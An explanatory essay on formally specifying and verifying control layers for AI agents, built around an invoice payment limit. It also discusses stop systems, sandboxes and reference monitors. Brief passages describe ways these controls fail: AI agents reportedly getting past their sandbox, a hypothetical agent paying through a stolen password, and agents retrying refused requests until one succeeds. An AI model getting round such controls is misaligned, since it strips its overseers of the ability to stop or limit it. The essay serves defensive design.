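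- **Approve** moves money from *reserved* to *spent*, so the sum stays the same.
- **Decline** and **Stop** set *reserved* to 0, so the sum can't rise.
- **Restart** changes neither amount.

This covers Next, and because *reserved* is never negative, spent ≤ 1,000. The proof is just as short for a limit of a million.

The clause "reserved ≥ 0" is needed because, without it, *reserved* could be −200 and *spent* could reach 1,200 without breaking the rest of the invariant. *Concordat* had a bug of this kind. When an agent hands work to another, it gives up part of its budget, and version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. The next version fixed the bug.

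### How a model checker searches

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, can check properties without an inductive invariant. It starts from the states that satisfy Init and computes every state reachable in one step, then in two, and so on, keeping a compact record of the states it has visited. It evaluates the properties in each new state. If one fails, TLC reconstructs the path from an initial state and prints it. Because TLC explores shorter paths first, this is normally a shortest path to a violation.

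Given the faulty invoice machine, a checker would therefore not return the story with 900, 80 and 40. It would return something like this, with each state written as (mode, spent, reserved):

(Running, 0, 0) → Hold 1,000 → (Awaiting approval, 0, 1,000) → Pay 1 → (Awaiting approval, 1, 1,000) → Approve → (Running, 1,001, 0)

Three steps are enough to show an engineer that Approve is relying on an old check.

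The difficulty is the number of states. With a limit of 10 instead of 1,000, *spent* and *reserved* have 11 possible values each, so with three modes there are at most 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 combinations. Each further waiting payment needs another variable, which multiplies the count by 11. Three waiting payments give 3 × 11 × 11³ = 43,923 combinations. With the real limit of 1,000, the same three payments give about three trillion.

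These counts are upper bounds. If payments of 1 are sent immediately and larger ones wait, the repaired machine with a limit of 10 and one waiting payment can reach only 67 of its 363 combinations. The number of reachable combinations still grows exponentially with the number of waiting payments, so engineers check a version with smaller numbers and hope that any error also appears there. The error in this example does, since the three-step trace also works with a limit of 10.

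Published models of payment systems are small for this reason. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) specifies in TLA+ what happens when a hotel reserves money on a guest's card at check-in and collects it later. The model has eleven variables and eight actions, with constants that adapt it to the documented rules of different payment providers. TLC checked eight invariants and three liveness properties for six sets of rules, visiting 4,096 distinct states in 4.4 seconds altogether.

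The first run of that model failed because Sharma had let the clock advance freely. TLC returned a four-step trace in which a reservation closed and time kept passing without the guest's money ever becoming due for release. In the corrected model, time can't pass the release deadline until the money has been released. The specification now requires prompt release, but tests are needed to check whether a real provider complies.

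### What "no error found" means

When a model checker finds no violations, that result covers only the model, within its chosen bounds, and not the program built from it. It also covers only the listed properties, so the model could still break a rule that nobody wrote down.

A checker can also find no violations because the model allows too little behaviour for any to occur. Sharma tested for this by breaking the specification in ten ways, for example by letting the provider release the same money twice. Each change violated the property it was aimed at. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies the same test to an AI agent model with 273 reachable states. Five invariants hold in every state, including that the agent stays within its budget and can't call a tool without a permission token, and the checker catches all five deliberately broken versions. Sharma notes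 that such tests show that each property can detect a violation, but not that the list of properties is complete.

### What specifications often leave out

The six actions describe a layer that never crashes, receives each message once and on time, and finishes every step before starting another. Checking this model can miss violations that occur when any of these assumptions is false.

**Crashes.** A crash is a step and belongs in the next-step relation. In that step, variables on disk keep their values and variables in memory return to their starting values. Suppose the layer keeps *reserved* in memory, while the approval screen has its own list of waiting payments. With 900 spent and 80 waiting for approval, the layer crashes and restarts with nothing reserved. It pays 40, then accepts the screen's approval and pays the 80, which brings the total to 1,020 again.

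The layer should also record each payment before sending it to the bank. If it sends the payment first and crashes before recording it, it will undercount the day's spending. If it records the payment first, a crash may leave it counting a payment that was never sent, which wastes part of the limit but can't cause overspending. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a payment service for AI agents that records first, and tested it by killing the service at 15 different points while it was sending a payment.

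*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a late message can cause overspending. Two agents, A and B, may make one payment each. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply is lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the pool. B spends that allowance as well, and then A's original payment completes, making three payments on a budget of two.

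Their protocol puts money in a separate "quarantined" category while the outcome of a payment is uncertain. The passage of time alone never releases it. The invariant extends "spent plus reserved" to

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

where "in transit" is budget on its way from one agent to another and "forfeited" is budget written off because nobody could establish what happened. The idea of reserving rights to protect a numerical limit comes from older database research, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge. Their bounded TLA+ checks catch a version of the protocol that refunds after a timeout. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for AI agents, has a similar rule: if it can't tell how much an operation used, and has no better measurement, it charges the maximum reserved. The invoice layer should likewise keep a payment in the running total when the bank's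 answer is *unknown*.

**Repeated and reordered messages.** Huang and colleagues model an unreliable connection as a queue from which the receiver may take any message, not just the oldest. To add duplicates, a modeller can let the receiver leave a message in the queue after reading it. Duplicates expose a fault in the invoice machine that the spending invariant doesn't catch. Approve pays whatever payment is waiting, so if the approval of the 80 arrives a second time while a payment of 300 is waiting, the layer pays the 300 without anyone's consent. An approval therefore has to carry the number of the request it belongs to, and Approve has to check that number against the number of the waiting request.

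In the model, Approve is a single step, but a program may read that a payment is waiting, send the order and only then update its records. If two managers approve the same payment at the same time, the program can read it as waiting both times and send two orders. The model can't produce this run unless its author splits Approve into separate steps for reading and writing.

Nandi and colleagues ran into a related problem. They had proved properties of their design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and the model treated reading a payment's status as changing nothing. In concurrent tests of the program, one process read that a payment was still open and paused while another recorded that the payment had finished. The first process then applied its outdated reading, and the service recorded a conflict that kept it from ever closing the accounts, although both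 readings had been correct when the provider gave them. The repaired service either holds a lock during each reading or attaches a version number so that it can reject outdated readings.

**Payments already under way at a stop.** Stopping the agent doesn't recall an order that the bank has received. The model by Nandi and colleagues therefore keeps a journal J of recorded payments, a set R of payments that could still happen, a set E of payments that have happened, and a "fence" that stops new entries. Its inductive invariant is

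R ∪ E ⊆ J

so every payment that has happened or still could is in the journal. A payment can enter R only if it is already in J, execution only moves it from R to E, and cancellation only removes it from R. Once the fence is up, J can't grow, so the list of payments to account for is final. Once R is also empty, no further payment can happen. A fence alone is not enough, and the Lean files include a run in which a payment goes through after it. Even an empty R doesn't tell the operator which payments went through, because a reply may have been lost. That requires truthful reports from the provider.

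**Failure of the layer itself.** If the whole invoice layer fails, no money leaves the account, because the agent has no other route to the bank. But if the process that listens for stop orders fails while the process that pays invoices keeps running, the mode stays at Running and a stop order has no effect. One remedy is to let Pay and Approve proceed only if the listener has sent a signal within the last second. The model then needs a variable for the time of the last signal and an action in which the listener fails.

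**Liveness.** A layer that refuses every payment breaks none of the safety rules. The table of actions doesn't exclude it either, because the next-step relation defines which steps are allowed without requiring any of them to happen.

Fairness assumptions fill that gap. A reasonable liveness property for the invoice layer is that every waiting payment is eventually approved, declined or expired. That outcome shouldn't depend on the approver, who may be on holiday, so the model needs an Expire action and the assumption that this action eventually happens once it is due. When Sharma removed the corresponding assumptions from the card model, liveness properties failed, as they should.

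A violation of liveness looks different from a three-step trace. As Dantas and colleagues explain, the usual method builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property, combines it with the model and searches for a cycle. The counterexample is a path into a loop that the system can repeat forever without the good thing happening. (Whether a monitor could enforce such a property on a running system is a separate question.)

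### Thirty properties for systems of agents

The invoice machine has one agent, whereas *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, October 2025) proposes a general specification for systems with many agents. The specification consists of two models. In the host-agent model, a central agent receives a user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, arranges them in a graph of their dependencies, and assigns them to other agents or tools. The task-lifecycle model is a state machine for a single sub-task, with states such as Ready, In progress, Failed, Retry scheduled and Error.

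There are 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the lifecycle, all written in temporal logic. In the samples below, AG means "in every reachable state", AF means "eventually, on every path" and AX means "in every possible next state".

| Property | Formula, simplified |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a response | AG(request → AF response) |
| The host uses an outside agent or tool only after validating it | AG(invoke(e) → validated(e)) |
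| A sub-task starts only after those it depends on have completed | AG(invoke(i) → every parent of i completed) |
| The host responds only after it has invoked every sub-task | AG(response → every sub-task invoked) |
| A sub-task in Error stays there | AG(error → AX error) |

Each formula is sensible alone, but they conflict if a sub-task fails permanently. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up share prices and then invest 1,000, and the price lookup ends in Error and stays there. The investment can't start, because the lookup never completed. The host must eventually respond to the user, but it can't respond until it has invoked every sub-task, so it can't even report the failure. The host could avoid this conflict by dropping the plan and making another. Allegrini and colleagues allow for this in prose, but these formulas contain no such step.

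A model checker would probably have found this conflict and returned a short trace showing it, but the paper doesn't report running one. Its case study argues in prose that particular properties protect particular parts of the system. The property about validation assumes that the validation module works correctly, which is a large part of what an attacker would try to defeat. The paper leaves deriving models from real code to future work. The framework is a useful catalogue of things to specify, but the paper doesn't verify the thirty properties or show that they are consistent with one another.

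### TraceFix: repairing a protocol with counterexamples

*TraceFix*, from May 2026, does run the checker. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use a language model to design the rules by which several agents share resources and exchange messages. The process has four steps:

1. The model lists the agents, the locks they share (a lock lets only one agent at a time use a resource) and the messages each may send to which other agent.
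2. It writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a notation close to ordinary program code that translates automatically into TLA+.
3. TLC searches all orders of events and all choices by the agents, with at most three messages waiting in any channel by default. It looks for states in which no agent can act (deadlock), two agents holding the same lock, and locks or messages left over at the end.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the trace and edits the PlusCal code, and the check runs again.

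One of the 48 test tasks has seven agents writing a long survey paper. In TLC's first counterexample, which was 97 steps long, the data analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. The reviewer then sent one researcher's section back for revision, and the researcher asked the analyst for new data. Because the analyst had already stopped, the researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer waited for the researcher, and the editor waited for the reviewer. The repair changed the analyst's rule from "stop after a fixed number of requests" to "stop when every researcher has reported being done". After a second repair, for a similar fault in the reviewer, TLC explored 7.7 million states and found no violation.

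When Claude Opus 4.6 designed the protocols, 30 of the 48 passed on the first attempt and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. The protocols for all nine tasks that involved only locks passed on the first attempt, so the difficulty was in exchanging messages, especially where an agent might have to retry.

To find out whether the repairs matter in practice, Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks with both a protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, for a total of 270 runs. With the failed protocols, 31.1% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock (agents keep acting but make no progress), compared with 14.1% with the verified ones. Testing alone might have missed such faults. In one task, TLC had found that a developer and a build process could each hold a lock that the other needed, but none of the nine runs of that protocol deadlocked,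 and the agents met every objective in the runs without injected faults.

The remaining 14.1% is possible because the agents receive the verified protocol as part of their instructions, and nothing forces them to follow its order. The runtime monitor rejects undeclared messages and locks, but it doesn't check that steps happen in sequence. A larger comparison, over all 48 tasks with the model gpt-5-mini, shows what different degrees of enforcement achieve:

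| How the agents coordinate | All objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the instructions, plus the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the instructions only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Free discussion in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator is the strictest arrangement and has the fewest deadlocks, but it completes little more than half as many runs as the monitor because it can't adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly. TLC could not have revealed this, since *TraceFix* checks no liveness properties. Xia and colleagues left them out on purpose. A reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times, so requiring every run to finish would rule out correct protocols.

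The repair loop also has a weakness when TLC runs out of time instead of finding an error, as happened in 5 of the 29 attempts. The language model may then shrink the search by removing retries or choices from the protocol. The result passes TLC's check but covers less than the original task required. In the paired comparison, one task repaired after a timeout did no better with the verified protocol than with the failed one, and another did only moderately better.

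## What turns a safety goal into a testable requirement?

The company's goal is that no more than 1,000 leaves its account in a day. A model checker can show that the invoice layer never orders the bank to pay out more than that. But if the bank adds a fee of 15 to each foreign transfer, and the layer sends three foreign payments that total 1,000, the account loses 1,045. The proof is correct, and its assumption held because the bank carried out each order once and for the stated amount. The goal still failed because nobody had written down the bank's fees.

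### World, machine and the assumptions between them

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the standard account of this gap in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, takes its definitions from them. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer system that the project will build and connect to it. Three kinds of statement follow:

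- **R**, the requirement, describes what people want to be true in the world. ("At most 1,000 leaves the account in a day.")
- **S**, the specification, describes what the machine does at the points where it touches the world. ("The layer's payment orders total at most 1,000 in a day.")
- **W**, the domain knowledge, describes how the world behaves whether or not anyone builds the machine. ("The bank carries out each order once, for the stated amount, and charges no fees to this account.")

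The engineers then have to show that

W ∧ S ⇒ R

which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the Zave–Jackson validation formula. Zave sums up the paper's view of requirements by writing that the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

S may mention only what the machine can sense or control. The layer can read an account number, but it can't observe whether the supplier behind it is genuine. A requirement about genuine suppliers therefore needs a statement in W that connects something the layer can observe, such as a place on the finance department's list, to whether the supplier is genuine. W must also be true already. Many companies only hope that the approver reads each invoice before approving it, so they can't include that statement in W.

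### The Airbus at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, even though its braking system had worked as designed. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Spoilers (panels that destroy the wing's lift) and thrust reversers are dangerous in flight, so the aircraft's computers kept both locked until they had signs that it was on the ground:

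| Device | Signs required |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or the wheels of both main landing gears turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed at both landing gears above 80% of a reference speed that a computer calculates |

The pilots could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers. After a wind shear warning, they approached about 20 knots faster than normal and banked right against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. According to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left leg was not compressed enough for the computer to register a landing, which delayed the spoilers and reversers by about nine seconds. When the left leg took the load, 1,275 metres of runway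 remained. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

R was that the braking devices work on the ground and stay locked in the air. S was the logic in the table. W had to connect the two in both directions:

on the ground ⇒ the signs are present

the signs are present ⇒ on the ground

At Warsaw, the second statement held, but the first was false for nine seconds because the aircraft was rolling along the runway on one leg. The software would still have passed a test against S. A designer could make the first statement more reliable by accepting one compressed leg as a landing, but this would make the second less reliable, since an aircraft can touch down on one wheel and bounce back into the air.

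The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the pilots continued a fast landing in an excessive tailwind when they could still have gone around. They also found that the design of the braking locks limited what the crew could then do.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the flight manual's description of the brakes in a notation developed by Lamport, which helped identify ambiguities and omissions. Such work improves the specification (S), but questioning the assumptions about the world (W) requires knowing how aircraft land in a crosswind. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, likewise finds that validating requirements depends heavily on this kind of expertise.

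### From hazards to constraints

Engineers can search for such gaps systematically by starting from what could go wrong. One method, STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis), works from a diagram of who controls what. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead. A filter between the network and the controls changes any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of its permitted airspace. This technique, called run-time assurance, has its own section below. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

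The analysis starts with five losses, from death or injury to a failed mission, and lists six hazards that could lead to them. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint. For example, "Aircraft violates minimum separation" becomes "Aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation". This constraint can't be tested yet because it doesn't specify a distance or the component responsible.

The next step supplies the component. For each signal in the diagram, the analysts ask what would happen if a controller sent it when it shouldn't, failed to send it when it should, sent it too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. For each dangerous answer they look for a way it could come about, and write a requirement to prevent it. These are three of the results for the filter's output:

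| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends a dangerous command | It gives the speed in feet per second where the receiver expects knots | The output uses the receiver's units and format |
| The filter corrects the network too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The filter finds a solution within a portion of the slot |
| The filter doesn't correct the network | Someone switches it off, then on again when the aircraft is already too close to the lead | The cockpit interface checks the separation and warns the crew before the filter goes back on |

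The third row would be hard to find by examining only the filter, because every component in it works. The second row still lacks a number. Hobbs and colleagues also leave several other numbers to the design stage, including the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms.

The analysis also produces many of the assumptions in W. It assumes that flights take place by day, in clear weather, with no other traffic nearby except perhaps a plane taking photographs. It also assumes that people in the air or on the ground will notice if conditions leave the planned range, and that nobody will attack the system. Yet its list of possible causes includes a malicious actor gaining control of the aircraft, which would contribute to all six hazards. Either the filter must cope with such an attack or another safeguard must ensure that the no-attack assumption holds.

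The same four questions apply to the invoice layer's stop order. The order might never take effect because the process that receives it has failed, or it might take effect late because it is queued behind 200 payment requests. It might end too soon if a software update restarts the layer in Running mode. And if anyone can send a stop order, someone could block payments to suppliers as a prank.

### The parts of a testable requirement

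A requirement is ready for testing when two people who watch the same run must agree on whether the system passed. That usually takes six pieces of information:

| Part | The stop order for invoices |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The layer receives a stop order from an authorised person |
| Condition | The layer is Running or Awaiting approval |
| Component | The control layer |
| Response | It enters Halted and sends no payment orders |
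| Deadline | Within one second, and until an authorised restart |
| Pass criterion | The network log shows no payment order between one second after the stop order's arrival and the restart |

A pass criterion must account for measurement error. Suppose no payment may leave more than one second after a stop order arrives, but the computer that times payments has a clock half a second behind the one that times the order. A payment that left 1.3 seconds after the order would appear to have left after 0.8 seconds, and the test would wrongly pass. The tester can take both times from one clock, or fail any payment that appears to leave more than half a second after the order.

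### One sentence in temporal logic

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts requirements in a restricted English with fixed places for most of these parts and translates them into temporal logic. If one tick of the clock is a tenth of a second, the first half of the stop rule might read:

Upon stop_order the control_layer shall within 10 ticks satisfy halted

Its meaning, slightly simplified, is

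(stop ⇒ F[0,10] halted) ∧ G((¬stop ∧ X stop) ⇒ X F[0,10] halted)

G means "at every tick", X means "at the next tick" and F[0,10] means "at some tick from now to ten ticks from now". The first part covers a stop order already present when the system starts, and the second covers every later moment at which the signal changes from absent to present.

This formula is weaker than most readers of the English sentence would expect. Suppose the order arrives at tick 0, the layer halts at tick 6, returns to Running at tick 7 and sends a payment at tick 8. The run satisfies the formula, which requires the layer to be halted at only one tick. Two more rules close the gap:

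G(halted ⇒ ¬pay)

G((halted ∧ ¬restart) ⇒ X halted)

A halted layer sends no payments, and it stays halted unless somebody restarts it.

People who write the formulas by hand also lose details. Hobbs and colleagues formalised some desirable flying habits for the wingman. In English, when the horizontal distance is below 500 feet, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should be behind the lead rather than in front of it. With the threshold filled in, the formula is

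distance < 500 ⇒ (separation > 50) ∧ (|angle| < 90)

This excludes a separation of exactly 50 feet, which the English wording allows. Another rule lets the wingman fly at or below the lead's altitude, but its formula requires the wingman to be strictly below. Neither difference matters much in flight. A third rule limits the closing speed to less than 10 feet per second, but its formula ends with an expression for the relative speed without comparing it to a limit, so the formula is neither true nor false. A tool that parses formulas would have rejected it.

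### A stop within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks jobs that run models on the company's research computers and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's account, explains how this works. Monitoring models examine other models' reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause a job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the server running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay comes from cached permissions, and OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

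The promise names a component, a response and a deadline. A specification would need more detail, beginning with when the clock starts. OpenAI counts from "a decision to intervene", whereas 凤凰网 counts from when Control Room receives the instruction. Suppose an engineer decides to stop a job, takes 20 seconds to find its number, and the last output appears 30 seconds after Control Room receives the order. The stop took 50 seconds by OpenAI's definition but 30 by 凤凰网's, so the same run fails under the first and passes under the second. Neither definition includes the time a monitor needs to notice that something is wrong, which may be much longer.

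A specification must also cover actions the job started before the stop. If a model has started a program that copies files to another computer, the program may keep running after the stop because it needs no further model output. The same problem arises in the invoice layer when the bank has already received a payment order. The requirement could be that the stop also ends every process the job has started, or that the system provides a complete list of the actions that will still finish.

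The effect of a network failure depends on which link breaks. Control Room is built so that model output stops if Control Room goes down, and according to 凤凰网 the servers also refuse requests if someone switches it off or tampers with it. That covers a broken link between Control Room and the servers, provided that a cached permission expires within the 35 seconds and no server can renew it alone. But if the link between the monitors and Control Room broke, Control Room would keep working normally, the permissions would stay valid, and the order to stop would never arrive. As with the invoice layer's stop listener, silence could count as an order to stop, but then every monitoring fault would halt harmless research.

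A fuller requirement might read: "No server shall return model output to a job, and no tool shall accept a call from it, more than 35 seconds after Control Room records a stop order for that job. If Control Room receives no signal from the monitors for 10 seconds, it shall record a stop order for every job they watch." An engineer could test both parts by disconnecting a cable.

### How much a clean test record supports

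Suppose engineers carry out 300 stop drills and every one succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 drills the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. The reasoning is that if one stop in a hundred failed, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need roughly 470 drills to support 1% again.

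Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Aviation authorities commonly require catastrophic failures to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the engineers run all 300 drills on one quiet night, with the same network settings and light load, they may learn little about a stop on a busy afternoon. Choosing the times more carefully would fix this.

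A failure bound from random tests does not hold against an opponent, because the opponent's inputs are not random. If the invoice layer mishandles one account number in a million, a test with 3,000 random numbers would miss the flaw 99.7% of the time, and the bound of 0.1% would be correct for random numbers. But a swindler who finds the bad number will use it for every payment, so the failure rate on those payments will be 100%. An AI agent can have the same effect without intending harm. If the layer refuses a request, the agent may try variations until one gets through, and if training rewards completed tasks, later versions may start with the variation that worked.

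A proof of S avoids this problem because it covers every input, whoever chooses it. Tests are more useful for the parts of W that don't depend on anyone with a stake in the outcome, such as how long the bank takes to answer. The assumptions about people are the hardest to support. For example, no number of honest approvals in a trial can establish that a swindler will never obtain a manager's password.

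### Can anyone write W for harms caused by AI?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is W (the assumptions about the environment) and the safety specification is R (the requirements).

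Andrew Dickson set out the sceptics' case the same year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof concerns symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Dickson argues that no sufficiently accurate model is in sight for the harms people fear most from AI, because those harms involve living bodies, human minds and whole societies. Even a good model would need precise measurements of the world's current state. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges that new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in aviation or nuclear power.

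Supporters reply that W can leave a quantity uncertain instead of predicting everything, but the proof must then hold for every value in the stated range. The invoice proof already treats the agent's requests this way. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wants a modelling language that can handle both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. A specification might then set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

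This reply works better for some harms than for others. Widening the ranges in W makes W more likely to be true, but it leaves fewer actions that anyone can prove safe. Engineers who run a power grid have equations for it and measured limits on demand, so they may be able to prove a useful controller safe under every condition in the range. Nobody has comparable limits on how millions of readers will react to an argument. A model wide enough to cover their reactions would have to allow almost any reaction, so publishing nothing would be the only action anyone could prove harmless.

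Sometimes a designer can avoid the problem by changing R. Proving that the products of a machine that makes DNA to order can never hurt anyone would require a model of the human body and of what customers might do. Proving that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list is far easier. The proof then depends on the experts who compiled the list, and researchers who need a new sequence have to wait, as a new supplier does in the invoice system.

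Ammann also proposes checking at run time whether observations agree with the world model. Such a check would have had evidence to use at Warsaw, where the recorded height above the ground never exceeded 2 feet during the nine seconds in which the left landing gear carried too little weight. But a monitor can detect a false assumption only if the evidence appears before the harm does and somebody has chosen to measure it.

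Neither side believes that anyone can prove W. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The two sides disagree about whether, for the worst harms, there is a W that is both true and strong enough to be useful. Dickson's argument on that point still stands, because the replies mostly describe how to reason about systems that engineers can already model in part.

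The main public attempt to put the proposal into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme, which ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched in 2024 under Dalrymple. It planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The programme has since narrowed its aims, dropping its plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this purpose. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

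Ammann, the new director, described the new plan in May 2026. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI now funds open-source tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The choice of cybersecurity fits the sceptics' argument but doesn't directly vindicate them, since the stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for an agreement. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall deals with data packets whose formats engineers have already defined, so its W can be short. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.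 For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the thesis suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency, although a consistent model can still be wrong about the disease.

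## Which actions can a control layer see and stop?

A verified firewall, Dalrymple's first choice for a demonstration, protects a power grid only from traffic that passes through the firewall. The invoice layer has the same limitation. Its proof shows that the layer never orders payments totaling more than 1,000 in a day, but this protects the company's money only if nothing else can order payments.

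### The reference monitor

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another protected resource. It must run on every such attempt, the programs it checks must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The control layer of an AI agent is a reference monitor for the agent's actions. The invoice layer could fail any of the three requirements. If the agent can write to the file that holds the running total, it can reset the total to 0 and spend another 1,000. If the layer is part of a large accounting package, nobody can check all the code that might change the total.

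The first requirement, complete mediation, is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose the company gives the agent an ordinary internet connection so it can look up exchange rates, and the agent uses a stolen password to pay suppliers through the bank's website. The layer's variable *spent* stays at 0 all day. The invariant spent + reserved ≤ 1,000 holds in every state, and the proof remains valid, but *spent* no longer measures what has left the account. Tests of the layer wouldn't reveal this either, because the layer correctly handles every request it receives.

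Finding every way a program can perform an action is hard. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule means what it appears to mean only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending. A program may have many of these, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target".

It is usually easier to remove all the routes and then add back the few that the agent needs. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining AI agents, works this way. It runs the agent in a sandbox (a restricted environment) whose only network route leads to a proxy, a program that forwards or refuses each connection. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a process that ignores the proxy settings still can't reach anything but the proxy. The proxy refuses a connection unless the destination, the port and the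 calling program all match an entry in the policy. NVIDIA warns that each permitted destination is a possible leak, because the agent can send it anything the agent can read.

Controls meant to isolate agents can fail in practice. The cryptographer Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's agents had found a way past theirs by late May 2026, and that the company's security team didn't act until July.

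### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Even a monitor that sees every action can't enforce every rule. Schneider considers monitors that observe a single run step by step as it happens and can halt the program before its next step. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

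The argument is short. Let p(σ) mean that the monitor accepts the run σ. Write τσ for a finite run τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] for the first *i* steps of σ. Any policy that the monitor can enforce meets three conditions:

1. A system satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) holds for each of its runs. The monitor sees only one run, so it has to judge each run by itself.
2. ¬p(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬p(τσ). If a beginning is unacceptable, so is every continuation. The monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending, because the program might stop there.
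3. ¬p(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(σ[..i]). Every unacceptable run is already unacceptable after some finite number of steps, because the monitor has to act at some particular moment.

Together these conditions imply that the policy is a safety property.

Schneider also shows how to build such a monitor from a state machine that has no transition for a forbidden step. For the rule against sending after reading, the machine starts in a state that allows everything, and reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no transition for sending. The monitor runs this machine alongside the program. If the program attempts a step that has no transition from the current state, the monitor halts it. The invoice layer works in nearly the same way, but it refuses the payment and lets the agent continue.

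Liveness properties fail the third condition. In an example from Schneider's paper, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop. Similarly, a layer that can only block the agent's steps can't ensure that a held payment ever gets an answer. The Expire action discussed earlier can, because the layer takes that step itself. Monitors that can insert their own steps as well as suppress the program's can enforce some properties beyond safety.

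Some safety properties are also unenforceable. One is the invoice interface's guarantee of an answer within two seconds, because halting the agent or the layer doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the count ran out. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. The layer can enforce a rule that no payment leaves more than one second after a stop order, because it can prevent the payment even though it can't prevent the second from passing.

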